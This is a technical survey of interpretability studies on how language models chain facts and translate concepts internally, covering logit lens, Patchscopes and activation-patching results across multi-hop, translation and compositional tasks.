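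The paper reports an average of 0.66, but this covers only six of the tasks and one model, Llama 3.1 8B. Over all 15 tasks, that model's average is about 0.60, and the other three models average between 0.48 and 0.57. The strength also depends heavily on which step the patch has to supply. For Llama 3.1 8B, the averages by type of task are:

| Type of task | First step | Second step |
|---|---|---|
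| Find a word, then change its case or language (9 tasks) | 0.93 | 0.21 |
| Select from a list, then do something with the item (6 tasks) | 0.31 | 0.98 |

The 0.98 is weaker evidence than it looks. The strength for capitalizing is 0.24 when the step follows an antonym but 0.99 when it follows picking the last item in a list. The difference is probably because the test prompt contains a single word, which is also the last item of a one-word list. A vector for the complete task, "take the last item and capitalize it", therefore gives the right answer even if the model has no separate representation of capitalizing. The same applies to the other list tasks.

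The 0.93 is more informative because the complete antonym task would turn "fast" into "Slow", which is wrong when the test asks only for an antonym. A high score means that at some layer the average vector makes the model give the antonym without capitalizing it. This agrees with the masking test, although Mistral 7B is an exception, with a strength of only 0.26 for antonyms in this task.

There is much less evidence of a separate rule for changing a word's case or language. A patch from the tasks that translate a landmark's country barely helped Llama 3.1 8B translate ordinary words, with strengths of 0.02 for French and 0.01 for Spanish. The vector may only have pushed the model toward naming a country. Yang and colleagues suggest that the second step may be more closely tied to the result of the first.

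### From "Paris" to "paris"

The researchers used the logit lens at the last token to test how the models carry out the tasks. They scored each candidate word by its reciprocal rank, which is 1 for first place, 1/2 for second and 1/3 for third, and averaged the scores over 500 prompts.

When Llama 3.1 8B had to name a country's capital city in lower case, the name with its usual capital letter scored highest in the middle layers. A few layers later its score fell, and the lower-case version overtook it. The researchers report similar shifts across their tasks.

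Sequential composition predicts this handoff, but two signals that form in parallel could also produce it, as in the "Frenchness" account of the champagne question. A middle layer might represent the idea of slowness without any particular spelling. The logit lens would then rank both "slow" and "Slow" highly, with the more common "slow" probably ahead, until a separate signal for a capital letter raised "Slow" above it.

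This alternative is harder to rule out here than for France and Paris, because the intermediate and the answer are the same word. In some of the list tasks, the intermediate and the answer differ more, as with Kenya and Nairobi. But Kenya is already in the prompt, so finding it in a middle layer is not surprising.

None of the three tests changes the intermediate word. If replacing "slow" with "cold" in a middle layer changed the answer to "Cold", that would show that the answer depends on that representation. It wouldn't show whether a later step capitalizes the word or a separate signal adds the capital letter, though for such a simple change there may be little difference between the two.

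### Instructions about format and tone

Yang and colleagues also tried masking on TRACE, a benchmark of complex instructions. A typical prompt asks for an introduction to Beijing and adds constraints, such as using the JSON data format and avoiding opinions. They selected 69 prompts that each had constraints on what to include, on format, and on tone and style. They hid the constraints from Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct but left the main request visible, and repeated this several times, each time starting the masking at a later layer. Another model, DeepSeek-V3, scored the responses from 0 to 10 on each constraint.

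Scores for format rose sharply when the mask started between layers 17 and 20. Scores for content and tone improved more gradually. The model therefore seems to need access to the format instructions until a fairly late layer.

This extends the finding about learning to more realistic prompts, but it doesn't test composition, because no constraint supplies an intermediate result for another. For example, a model doesn't need to choose a tone before it can write JSON. The researchers also note that their 15 tasks have unusually distinct steps, and that masking may separate similar steps less clearly.

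### "Flower" between French and Chinese

Translation is the most studied case of finding a concept and then putting it into a particular form. In *Do Llamas Work in English?*, Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 several French words with their Chinese translations, followed by "fleur", the French for "flower". The correct continuation was the Chinese word, and the prompt contained no English, but the logit lens showed "flower" in the middle layers.

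The pattern was similar in the 7B, 13B and 70B models. In roughly the first half of the layers, neither the English nor the Chinese word had a noticeable probability. The probability of the English word then rose sharply, and the Chinese word overtook it only near the end. In the 70B model, English dominated in layers 41 to 70 of 80. English also came before Chinese when the model had to fill in a missing word from its definition.

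Wendler and colleagues argue that Llama 2 doesn't necessarily translate everything into English first, even though about 90% of its training text is in English. They found that most of each middle-layer vector lay in directions that don't affect the choice of the next token. In their view, the model represents the concept of a flower, and English words happen to lie closest to that concept. The logit lens would then show "flower" even if the model had not chosen the English word.

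### Changing the language without changing the concept

In *Separating Tongue from Thought*, Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024) used activation patching to find out at which layers Llama 2 7B represents the language and the concept. One prompt asked for the Italian translation of the German word for "book", and another asked for the Chinese translation of the French word for "lemon". They copied the last-token vector from the book prompt into the lemon prompt, one layer at a time.

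| Layer of the patch | Model's answer |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "Lemon" in Chinese |
| 12 to 16 | "Lemon" in Italian |
| After 16 | "Book" in Italian |

"Lemon" in Italian isn't the correct answer to either prompt. It shows that by layer 12 the last token already carries the instruction to answer in Italian, but not yet the concept of a book. The model still expresses the concept in the output language only at the end, so the order in which a model picks up the parts of a task can't establish the order in which it carries them out.

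The order also varies between tasks. Dumas and colleagues note that parallel work on factual questions found the opposite order, with the concept appearing before the language.

The researchers then tested whether the model represents a concept the same way across languages. If the vectors for "book" in German, Dutch, Chinese, Spanish and Russian are five different representations, their average should be a confusing mixture. If all five contain the same concept plus some information about the language, averaging should preserve the concept. When the researchers inserted the average into the French-to-Chinese translation prompt, the model translated the concept better than it did with a vector from a single language. They found the same improvement in Mistral, Qwen, newer Llama models and Aya 23, a model built to be multilingual.

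Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages didn't produce this improvement, so the gain apparently comes from combining languages. This is good evidence that the languages share a representation of the concept. It doesn't show that the representation is language-neutral, because a model that converted all five words into an English-like form would produce the same result.

Lindsey and colleagues found a similar separation in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used attribution graphs to study the prompt "The opposite of 'small' is" in English, French and Chinese. The three graphs shared features for smallness, antonyms and largeness, while other features tracked the language and helped select the right word for "large". When the researchers replaced the antonym features with synonym features, Claude gave a synonym in the prompt's language. Replacing the features for "small" with those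 for "hot" produced the word for "cold", and changing the language features changed the language of the answer.

These interventions are much stronger evidence for separate components than the change from "slow" to "Slow". English still had a special role, because the shared features had stronger direct connections to English words than to words in the other languages.

### Which language, then what to say

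In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) tested whole sentences instead of single words. They looked for sentences that a model translated well in one direction and badly in another, and copied the last-token vector from the good run into the bad one. As a control, they also used a vector from a good translation of an unrelated sentence.

In Gemma 3 4B, patching in a layer-16 vector from a translation into English made the model switch to English. A vector from an unrelated sentence worked just as well, so the patch supplied the language but no content. At layer 17, a vector from the same sentence began to improve the translation, while one from a different sentence made it worse. In a multiple-choice reading test, accuracy with the matching vector rose from 22% at layer 16 to 71% at layer 17. With an unrelated vector, accuracy stayed near the 25% expected from guessing.

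The order was the same in three models:

| Model (layers) | Switch to English | Content | Choice between closely related languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B (34) | 16 | 17 | 24 |
| Qwen 3.5 9B (32) | 18 | 19 | 28 |
| Llama 3.1 8B (32) | 13 | 14 | 24 |

Qian and Scherrer describe this as a default to English, then the content, and finally the specific language. The evidence for the last stage is weaker than the table suggests. It comes from pairs such as Swedish and Norwegian Nynorsk, or Russian and Ukrainian, and in Gemma the patch changed the language in at most 12% of those cases.

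"Default" may also be too strong a word for the earliest stage. The vectors that switched the output to English came from prompts that asked for English, and the output switched to other common Latin-alphabet languages at about the same depth, which is consistent with the early switch to Italian in Llama 2. The model may receive the instruction for any common language early and settle only the harder distinctions late.

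As in the geography puzzles on Gemma 2, the experiment covers only the last token, so the content might form earlier elsewhere.

### English words or language-neutral concepts?

Researchers disagree about what the middle layers contain. Schut, Gal and Farquhar (2025) argue in *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* that models make key decisions in a representation closest to English, whatever the language of the prompt. In French, German, Dutch and Mandarin sentences, the logit lens showed that models represented words with substantial meaning in an English-like form before translating them. The researchers also steered models by adding vectors to their activations. Vectors computed from English text worked better than those computed from text in the language the model was reading and writing.

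The steering result is harder to dismiss than the logit lens readings because steering changes the model's behavior. But a shared concept space that lies closer to English could also produce this result. Vectors from English text might represent the concept more cleanly because the model was trained on far more English.

The dominant language in a model's training data, rather than English specifically, seems to determine which words the logit lens finds. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) compared Llama with Baichuan 2, whose training emphasized Chinese. Llama's middle-layer representations were closer to English words when it processed Chinese text, while Baichuan 2's were closer to Chinese words when it processed English text.

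Wu and colleagues also tested BLOOM, which was trained on a more balanced mix of languages. No language clearly dominated its middle layers, and the tokens nearest to the vectors there were mostly symbols without an obvious meaning. Even so, English sentences and their Chinese translations had more similar vectors in these layers than unrelated sentences did. BLOOM appears to have a shared space that doesn't correspond to the words of any one language.

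Even in models that favor English, many of the readable intermediate words are in other languages. In *The Translation Barrier Hypothesis*, Bafna, Li and colleagues (2025) examined single-word translation in Llama 3.1 8B and Aya 23 8B. English made up 48.5% of the correct intermediate words in Llama and 30.7% in Aya. Most of the others were in languages with plenty of training text.

Calling the middle layers "language-neutral" can also be an overstatement. Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, compared 400,000 sentences in Spanish, Portuguese and French, using the 16-layer model Llama 3.2 1B. In layers 1, 8 and 16, about 98% to 99% of the sentence vectors were closest to the average for their own language, so the middle layers still contain clear information about the language. This doesn't contradict the averaging experiment,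 because one vector can hold both a shared concept and information about the source language. It also doesn't show that later layers use that information.

The evidence best fits the view that languages share concepts in the model, and that these concepts lie closer to the words of its main training language. Little evidence supports the strongest version of the English account, in which the model must produce an English word before a Chinese one. A more direct test would remove the information specific to the word "flower" from the middle layers while preserving the concept, and check whether the model can still give the Chinese word.

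### When the model has the answer but says something else

If a model computes a concept before the word for it, some wrong answers should come from failing to turn the right concept into the right word. Bafna and colleagues looked for such failures in translations from Spanish, Hindi and Telugu into 36 languages, or 108 language pairs. They used the logit lens to check whether a correct translation appeared in any language before the final layer. If it did but the final answer was wrong, they attributed the error to the conversion into the target language.

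These conversion errors made up more than half of all failures in 78% of the language pairs for Llama and 65% for Aya. They were especially common when the target language had little training text, and accounted for 91% of Llama's failures from Spanish to Marathi. Aya often failed at an earlier step on Telugu words, apparently because it didn't identify their meaning. Llama 3.1 70B made fewer conversion errors than the 8B model, but they still accounted for a large share of its failures.

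The scoring probably overstates the problem somewhat, because it counted the intermediate as correct if it matched in any of several layers and dozens of languages, but checked the final answer only once. The intended language also affected how often the intermediate was correct, so finding the concept isn't entirely independent of that language.

Models can fail on factual questions in a similar way. Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Multilinguality*, asked Llama 2 7B in Chinese for the capital of Canada. The English word "Ottawa" was readable in the middle layers, but the model answered with the Chinese word for Toronto. Across 12 languages, the correct answer typically began to rise around layer 12, and the shift to the target language began around layer 28 of 32. When the model answered incorrectly, the wrong answer usually overtook the correct one during this shift.

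A weak translation step may not fully explain the error, since Toronto is a different city and not a mistranslation of Ottawa. The Chinese prompt may also activate a direct association between Canada and its largest city, which then outweighs the correct answer in the last layers. If so, the two routes compete, much as the bridge entity competed with the answer in the question about Mozart's mother's spouse.

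To test the role of the last layers, Wang and colleagues replaced them with a linear map:

f(h) = W · h + b

Here h is the vector at a late layer, and f(h) estimates what the final vector would be in a successful answer. They fitted W and b separately for each language, using questions the model had answered correctly. Skipping the remaining layers and using f(h) instead raised average accuracy from 71.5% to 76.1% in Llama 2 and from 43.2% to 51.7% in a small version of BLOOM. Fine-tuning on the same number of examples helped Llama less and made BLOOM worse.

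Bypassing the late layers reduces errors, which is better evidence than the logit lens provides that those layers cause some of them. But the net gain equals only about 15% of each model's mistakes. The linear map may be too simple to repair the rest, or those errors may begin in earlier layers. *Paths Not Taken* (2025) identifies both kinds of failure. Models sometimes form the correct English answer but then give a wrong answer in the target language, and sometimes never form the correct English answer.

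Training can also change how a model reaches its answer. *PolyFact* (2026) describes a model that ranked the correct English answer high but its equivalent in the target language low. The researchers then fine-tuned the model with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, to answer consistently across languages. In their examples, the target-language answer then began to rise in early layers and overtook the English one later. They suggest that the model had learned to produce the answer more directly, relying less on an English intermediate.

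## From film to director's birth year: answers with no visible intermediate

Given the film "Cape Fear", a model can answer "1942", the year the film's director, Martin Scorsese, was born. This question has the same structure as the Dallas question, with Scorsese as the bridge entity. But when Llama 3 3B answers such questions correctly, the logit lens shows no clear sign of the director before the birth year appears.

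Khandelwal and Pavlick report this result in *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (2025) and conclude that language models solve some two-step tasks by computing the intermediate and others directly. Lindsey and colleagues' graph of the Dallas question contained both a path through Texas and a direct edge from Dallas to Austin. In Khandelwal and Pavlick's study, models seem to use only the direct route for some tasks.

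### Eighteen tasks

The study covers 18 tasks:

| Input → intermediate → answer | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Word → antonym → Spanish, German or French | 3 | bogus → authentic → auténtico |
| Book, song or film → its creator → birth year | 3 | Cape Fear → Martin Scorsese → 1942 |
| Landmark or park → country → capital | 2 | Taq-i Kisra → Iraq → Baghdad |
| Person → university → its founder or founding year | 2 | Ezra Abbot → Bowdoin College → James Bowdoin |
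| Product → company → CEO or headquarters | 2 | NES-101 → Nintendo → Shuntaro Furukawa |
| Number → a changed or rewritten number → its double | 4 | 699 → 709 → 1418 |
| Word → without its last letter → reversed | 1 | responsible → responsibl → lbisnopser |
| Color code → rotated hue → color name | 1 | 8a735a → 598a73 → dimgray |

Each prompt contains ten solved examples and a new input, without naming either step. In the film task, the examples pair ten titles with years, and the model has to infer that these are the directors' birth years. Khandelwal and Pavlick usually left the steps unnamed because naming them might push the model toward computing the intermediate.

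### How large is the compositionality gap?

Depending on the task, Llama 3 3B failed the combined question in 20% to 100% of the examples where it could do every step separately. How often it could do the separate steps in a task also did not predict how often it could combine them. The r² between the two rates, which is the share of the variation in one that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for, was 0.00.

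The researchers then compared more models on four of the tasks, with 100 examples of each:

| Models compared | Compositionality gap |
|---|---|
| Llama 3, from 1B to 405B parameters | 72% → 39% |
| OLMo 2, from 1B to 32B parameters | 74% → 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3 and its reasoning counterpart, DeepSeek-R1 | 41% → 31% |
| GPT-4o and the reasoning model o4-mini | 49% → 18% |

The gap shrinks as models grow, but by less each time, and it didn't shrink at all between the 70B and 405B versions of Llama 3.

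The reasoning models could write up to 2,000 tokens before answering, so a shortage of layers can't easily explain their remaining gap. Some of the gap probably comes from models not recognizing the task. When the researchers added an instruction such as "Add 100, multiply by 2", the gap fell more steeply with model size, and Llama 3 70B came much closer to closing it. The figures in the table therefore reflect both how well models chain the steps and how well they infer those steps from ten examples.

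### Scoring an intermediate from 0 to 1

To see how the models reach their correct answers, the researchers applied the logit lens at every layer and at each token from the new input to the point where the answer begins. They recorded the rank of the first token of the intermediate among all the tokens in the vocabulary. The score for an example is the highest reciprocal rank the intermediate reaches anywhere:

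score = max over layers and positions of (1 / rank)

Suppose that, at the best position in each layer, the first token of "Martin Scorsese" ranks 400th at layer 8, 25th at layer 14 and 40th at layer 20. The reciprocal ranks are 0.0025, 0.04 and 0.025, so the score is the largest of these, 0.04. If "authentic" ranks 50th, 1st and 3rd at the same layers, its reciprocal ranks are 0.02, 1 and 0.33, and its score is 1.

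Some tasks allow the steps in either order. For example, a model could translate "bogus" into Spanish and then find the Spanish antonym, or find the English antonym first and then translate it. In those tasks, either intermediate counts.

The main analysis uses Llama 3 3B and includes only examples where the model solved both the individual steps and their combination. It excludes six tasks that had fewer than ten such examples, leaving twelve tasks.

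### Antonyms are visible, directors are not

In nearly every example of the antonym-to-Spanish task, the English antonym rises clearly in the middle layers, and the Spanish word follows. In the film task, the director's score is very low in nearly every example. The visibility of the intermediate can differ even between tasks with the same structure, such as adding 10 and doubling versus adding 100 and doubling.

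Of all examples, 82% score either below 0.1 or at least 0.5. Khandelwal and Pavlick interpret this as a split between two mechanisms. The figures for four other models were similar, from 77% to 85%.

The split is less striking than it sounds, because reciprocal rank pushes scores toward the extremes. A score of at least 0.5 means the intermediate reached first or second place, and a score below 0.1 means it never entered the top ten. Only ranks 3 to 10 fall in between. Llama 3's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so if the best ranks were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, nearly 90% of examples would still land in one of the two outer groups. An intermediate that peaks at rank 25 also counts as absent, even though it ranks above more than 99.9% of the vocabulary.

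The consistency within tasks is much better evidence, because a smooth spread of ranks wouldn't put almost all the antonym examples at one end and almost all the film examples at the other.

A visible intermediate has little to do with success. Across tasks, the r² between the average score and accuracy was 0.22. Pooled over all tasks, the intermediate looks fainter in failures than in successes, but the researchers attribute this mostly to the different mix of tasks in the two groups. Within single tasks, the intermediate is often clearly visible even when the model gets the combination wrong, as in Llama's and Pythia's failed queries about people.

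### Tasks that one fixed vector can solve

Khandelwal and Pavlick propose that the arrangement of a model's vectors for inputs and answers explains why it computes the antonym but not the director.

A model has an embedding vector for each token it reads and an unembedding vector for each token it can produce. Let e(x) be the average embedding of the tokens in the input, and u(y) the unembedding vector of the answer's first token. A task is a "translation", in the geometric sense of shifting every point by the same amount, if one vector t works for all its examples:

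e(x) + t ≈ u(y)

In two dimensions, suppose one film is at (1, 0) with its answer at (4, 2), and another is at (2, 1) with its answer at (5, 3). Adding t = (3, 2) takes each film to its answer. If the task is a translation, the answer for a third film at (0, 2) should be near (3, 4).

A transformer could do such a task easily, because its layers add vectors to the residual stream. It could add the vector t without representing the director.

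The researchers fitted t on 100 examples of each task and measured how closely e(x) + t pointed toward the right answer on the remaining examples. Tasks with a better fit had a weaker intermediate, with an r² of 0.65 across the twelve tasks and an average r² of 0.66 over five models. The relationship is strong, but three of the twelve tasks involve antonyms and share their first step.

But the fit may not measure what the explanation needs. The best t in the least-squares sense is simply the average answer vector minus the average input vector:

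t = mean(u) − mean(e)

Shuffling the birth years among the films would not change either average, so it would not change t. The fit can therefore be good just because the answers in a task resemble one another, as years do. The average embedding of "Cape" and "Fear" probably contains very little information about who directed the film.

Consistent with this, the paper also reports that the strength of the intermediate was related to how well a translation fitted the second step alone (r² = 0.51), but not to how well it fitted the first step (r² = 0.02). Only the second step has the same answers as the full task. Comparing the real fit with the fit on shuffled pairs would show how much of the 0.65 comes from similar answers.

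Another problem is that Llama 3 splits numbers into groups of up to three digits, so "1942" becomes "194" and "2". In the forward pass that the study examines, the model has to produce only "194", the decade. A film's period is a fair guide to the decade of its director's birth, even if the model hasn't identified the director. The last digit is harder to infer from the period, but the model produces it in the next forward pass, so the director might become visible only there.

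### The director might be there but unreadable

A simpler reason the logit lens could miss Scorsese is that the study tests for the first token of each intermediate. That token is the whole word for most antonyms, but for a director it is usually a first name shared with many other people. A model could represent Scorsese clearly without the logit lens showing "Martin" as a likely next token.

When asked for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* and *The Nutcracker*, Claude answered "Russian". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* estimated a vector for the whole name "Tchaikovsky" from passages in which that name comes next, and did the same for "Beethoven". Swapping these vectors changed the answer to "German", but swapping the Jacobian lens directions for the names' first tokens, "tch" and "beeth", did not. On 126 multi-hop questions, the standard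 lens found intermediates much less often as their names grew longer.

Information can affect the output without being readable in the lens. When Claude continued a passage with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines at about the right place, but no numbers appeared there. When the researchers asked for the line length, the count appeared and Claude answered correctly. Claude evidently keeps track of the length in both cases.

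Arithmetic on facts shows a milder version of this. Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, asked DeepSeek V3 questions such as the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon. When the model answered correctly at once, the logit lens showed the sum clearly at the answer position but the two atomic numbers only weakly. With ten meaningless dots between question and answer, both numbers became readable at the dots. The model is unlikely to have memorized many such sums, so it probably retrieves both numbers with or without the dots. These are two parallel lookups rather than a chain, but they show that a faint reading is weak evidence that the model skipped an intermediate step.

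### What Patchscopes and patching add

Khandelwal and Pavlick repeated their analysis with a version of Patchscopes. They inserted each hidden vector into a prompt that repeats unrelated tokens in pairs, so that the model tends to repeat whatever the vector represents. The results were broadly similar. In tasks with a visible intermediate, the intermediate rose before the answer or at the same time. Rising at the same time is weaker evidence for two stages, although the intermediate and the answer could be at different token positions.

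The link with geometry fell from an r² of 0.65 to 0.30. The researchers suggest that the logit lens is better suited to finding these intermediates. The drop also means that the strength of the geometric explanation depends a good deal on the tool.

This check does little to settle whether the director is missing, because this version of Patchscopes also reads one token at a time. The version that Biran and colleagues used lets the model describe a vector in several words, and it often recovered names such as John Lennon. Applying that version to the film task would be a fairer test of whether the model represents Scorsese.

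The researchers also used activation patching on pairs of tasks with the same first step. For example, one prompt might ask for the German antonym of "philosophical" and another for the Spanish antonym of "bogus". They took a vector from the German run where the English antonym "practical" was most visible and inserted it at layer 18 of the Spanish run. If later layers use the antonym, the model should move toward "práctico", the Spanish for "practical", which isn't the right answer to either prompt. The test with Bern in Gemma 2 used the same logic.

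On average, the original Spanish answer's score fell by 0.95, while the new Spanish word's score rose by only 0.20. The new German word's score rose by 0.24, so the vector also contained either the finished German answer or the instruction to use German. The experiment supports the idea that the antonym plays a role, but the patch lowered the old answer's score more than it raised the new one's.

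The effects were smaller in the tasks about companies, but within those tasks they were larger for examples where the intermediate had been visible. This is some evidence that the score separates different kinds of processing. In the arithmetic tasks, the patch mainly raised the answer to the prompt it came from, so it may only have transferred an answer the model had already computed.

None of this tests the film task, the paper's clearest case of direct computation. The method needs two tasks that share a first step, and the list has no second question about a film's director. Adding one about the director's nationality would make the test possible. If a vector from the nationality prompt could change the answer to another director's birth year, the intermediate would be present even though it isn't visible.

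### Questions without shortcuts

The model may also have learned some pairs of film and birth year directly. A biography of Scorsese gives his birth year and mentions *Cape Fear*, so the title and the year occur together in ordinary text. Khandelwal and Pavlick chose well-known subjects, partly by IMDb vote count, which probably makes such pairings more common. They left out parks and landmarks in capital cities, but they didn't remove questions whose subject and answer appear together in training text. Their direct examples could therefore include both memorized answers and answers produced by a general computation from films to years.

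Sohee Yang and colleagues designed a later evaluation to exclude these shortcuts. In one of its queries, the model must name the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The bridge is 1984 and the answer is the United States, but a model could also give that answer because of Johansson's nationality or because the United States is a common answer. The researchers removed queries whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training, and queries that a model could guess or answer from part of the prompt.

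They then measured how often a model answered the full query when it knew both single facts. The scores quoted earlier alongside Gemma's puzzles, 80% for country bridges and 5% for year bridges, come from this evaluation. These scores correspond to compositionality gaps of 20% and 95%. Models did much better when they could write out the intermediate step.

These numbers show that a single average for "two-hop reasoning" depends heavily on which bridges a dataset contains. They don't predict performance on the film task, where the bridge is a person and the answer is a year. The dataset also has to exclude shortcuts. Yang and colleagues reported a figure of more than 80% of prompts for some query types in Llama 2, but they used their earlier dataset, which did not exclude shortcuts.

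With shortcuts removed, models did better on the types of query where they more often represented the intermediate. In the 18 tasks, the link between the intermediate's visibility and accuracy was weak. This may be because a model with a shortcut can answer correctly without the intermediate, while a model without one relies on it more. But the two studies also used different questions, and country names are easier to read from a vector than directors' names. Rescoring the film task using only films that never appear in text with their director's birth year would separate these explanations.

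Putting the facts in the prompt is another way to prevent memorized answers. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) used seven short sentences that give three people's birth years, match three other people to those years, and ask about one of the second group. Guessing among the three years would be right 33.3% of the time. Transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, reached only about 50%, and most of their advantage over guessing disappeared when the researchers added 500 tokens of unrelated text. Missing knowledge can't explain the low accuracy, since the prompt supplies every fact.

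### Newer models do better on number bridges

The 5% figure for years no longer reflects what the strongest models can do with numerical bridges. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt asked questions such as "What element has atomic number (the age at which Tesla died)?" The bridge is 86 and the answer is radon. The two facts are unrelated, so they are unlikely to appear together in training text. Always guessing the most common answer would score below 5%.

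GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-hop questions right, Claude Opus 4 got 17% and Gemini 3 Pro got 46%. When the numbers from 1 to 300 followed the question as filler, Opus 4 got 31% and Gemini got 60%. Filler adds no layers, but it gives the model more token positions to work with before it has to answer.

Greenblatt couldn't switch off Gemini's reasoning, so he counted any response with visible reasoning as wrong. There is a small chance that some answers still relied on hidden reasoning. The scores also include questions where the model didn't know one of the facts, so they may understate its ability to combine facts it does know. On a selection of more familiar facts, Opus 4's score rose from 31% to 52%, while Gemini's fell to 53%.

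These results make shortcuts an unlikely explanation for most of the correct answers, because few texts connect Tesla's age at death, 86, with radon. The results can't show where in the network 86 appears, or whether it appears before the answer.

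## Three- and four-hop questions: answers that appear before the intermediate

If a model works through a chain of facts one at a time, longer chains should take it deeper into the network. In a four-hop question, the three bridge entities should become readable in order, followed by the answer. Liu and colleagues tested this on GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, and on Llama 3 8B. When Llama was given four-hop questions, the answer became readable, on average, before even the first bridge entity. They call this "layer-order inversion" and conclude that models don't generally resolve a chain one hop after another.

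### Tokyo before Sony

The questions come from MQuAKE, a dataset that lists the fact behind every hop. A four-hop question might ask for the capital of the country of citizenship of a founder of the company that makes the Walkman. The chain is Walkman → Sony → Akio Morita → Japan → Tokyo.

Liu and colleagues kept the questions for which a model got both the full question and each individual fact right. They applied Patchscopes at the last token of the subject ("Walkman") and at the last token of the question, and recorded the first layer at which each entity appeared in a description. The table gives the averages.

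| Model and length of chain | Questions | First bridge at the subject | Answer at the last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J, two hops | 233 | Layer 4.4 | Layer 8.4 |
| GPT-J, three hops | 133 | Layer 3.6 | Layer 5.1 |
| GPT-J, four hops | 42 | Layer 5.4 | Layer 9.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, two hops | 609 | Layer 4.6 | Layer 10.1 |
| Llama 3 8B, three hops | 330 | Layer 4.1 | Layer 4.6 |
| Llama 3 8B, four hops | 275 | Layer 5.6 | Layer 4.2 |

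The answer appears before the first bridge only in the last row. Llama's three-hop questions partly fit this pattern, because the answer appears slightly after the first bridge but well before the second, which appears at the subject at layer 7.4. GPT-J's four-hop questions show the expected order, though there are only 42 of them.

At the last token of Llama's four-hop questions, the answers appear in the reverse order of the chain. In the Walkman example, Tokyo would appear at layer 4.2, Japan at 6.1, Morita at 13.2 and Sony at 19.4.

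If these readings are right, they rule out a strict chain. At layer 4, the last token can read only what lower layers have written at the subject. If "Sony" isn't there until layer 5 or 6, the model can't have used it to get "Tokyo" at layer 4.

### How much of the inversion is noise?

Layer 4 is very early for any decoding tool, and luck can affect when an entity first appears because one accidental mention is enough. Suppose each layer's descriptions in a 32-layer model have a 20% chance of mentioning Japan, whatever the vector contains. Japan will then first appear, on average, at about the fifth layer. For an entity with a 5% chance per layer, the average is about the twelfth.

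Common words therefore seem to show up early. Long chains probably often end in countries, capitals and other frequent names, while the first bridge is more often an obscure person or company. The description prompt could add to this bias toward common names, since its examples are a Middle Eastern country, an American actor and a South Korean company. Applying Patchscopes to vectors from unrelated questions would show how often "Tokyo" appears by chance.

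Liu and colleagues instead discarded the 90% of descriptions least similar to the original question. Filtering across the whole dataset put Llama's four-hop answer at layer 5.8 and the first bridge at 5.9. Filtering separately for each question put them at 5.1 and 5.9. The answer still appears first, but its lead shrinks from 1.4 layers to 0.2 or 0.8. For three-hop questions, the second filter moves the answer from layer 4.6 to 7.4, after both bridges.

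Filtering by similarity to the question is also imperfect. An accidental "Tokyo is the capital of Japan" is quite similar to a question about a capital, so it might pass the filter.

The counts for individual questions are better evidence than the averages. Among Llama's questions where Patchscopes found both entities, the answer came strictly before the first bridge in 37% of two-hop cases, 46% of three-hop cases and 70% of four-hop cases. If the order were random, the four-hop figure would be about 45%, after allowing for ties. The 95% confidence interval for the observed 70% is 61% to 77%, so chance doesn't explain the four-hop result, but the answers could also appear early because they are common words.

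In two-hop questions, the answer appears on average more than five layers after the bridge, yet the order reverses in more than a third of them, which shows how noisy the method is. The counts also leave out most of the data, since Patchscopes found both entities in only 116 of the 275 four-hop questions.

### Can Llama really chain four facts?

A larger concern is that Llama may not go through the chain at all. When it knew each individual fact, it correctly answered 59% of two-hop questions and 41% of both three- and four-hop questions. If it were chaining the facts, its accuracy should have been lower on four hops than on three.

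Other measurements cast doubt on Llama 3 8B's four-hop score on MQuAKE. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, every model Greenblatt tested, including Gemini 3 Pro, was at or near chance on four-hop questions that were hard to guess. The two datasets use different facts, but Llama 3 8B is unlikely to be better at chaining four facts than a much stronger model from 2025. Many of its correct MQuAKE answers probably come from association. For example, the Walkman is a famous Japanese product, so "Walkman" and "capital" are enough to suggest Tokyo, even if the model never recalls Sony or Morita.

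MQuAKE uses real facts, unlike the invented ones that Balesni and colleagues used. Checking that a model knows each fact doesn't show that it used those facts to answer the question. Biran and colleagues' deletion test would help check this. If Llama still answers "Tokyo" after the experimenter removes the founder from the question, the case provides little evidence about how models compose facts.

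Layer-order inversion may therefore be mostly a sign of shortcuts. If so, a correct answer to a long question is weak evidence that the model chained several facts. The inversion would not show that models which do chain facts resolve them in the wrong order.

### Broad recall first, selection later

Liu and colleagues propose a different explanation called probabilistic recall-and-extract. In shallow layers, the MLPs at each token recall many facts related to the text so far, including facts from late in the chain. In deeper layers, attention at the last token selects the relevant ones. The last token has access to the whole question, so the MLPs there can recall Tokyo before the model has identified Sony.

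They write the probability of the right answer as a sum over routes, which in simplified form is

P(answer) ≈ P(chain) · p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ + P(direct) · q + other routes

Here p₁ to pₙ are the chances of recalling each entity from the one before it, and q is the chance of recalling the answer directly. If each hop succeeds 80% of the time, the chain works 64% of the time for two hops and 41% for four. The direct route doesn't have to get weaker as the question gets longer, so long questions should depend on it more. This matches the rise in inversions from two hops to four.

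To test whether early recall affects the output, the researchers added random noise to the subject's input vector and saved the resulting activations. They then ran the normal question and replaced one activation at a time with its noisy version. The more the probability of the right answer fell, the more that activation mattered.

In GPT-J, replacing shallow activations near the end of the question did more damage than replacing those at the subject, and the damage grew with the number of hops. In Llama, shallow activations near the end mattered much less than those at the subject. Deep attention at the last token had a clear effect that also grew with the number of hops, as expected from the selection stage.

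The two pieces of evidence for early recall come from different models. The answer appears before the intermediate in Llama's four-hop questions, but the shallow activations at the end matter most in GPT-J, where the four-hop answer appears about four layers after the first bridge. In Llama, the early trace of Tokyo may be real and still have little influence on the model's output.

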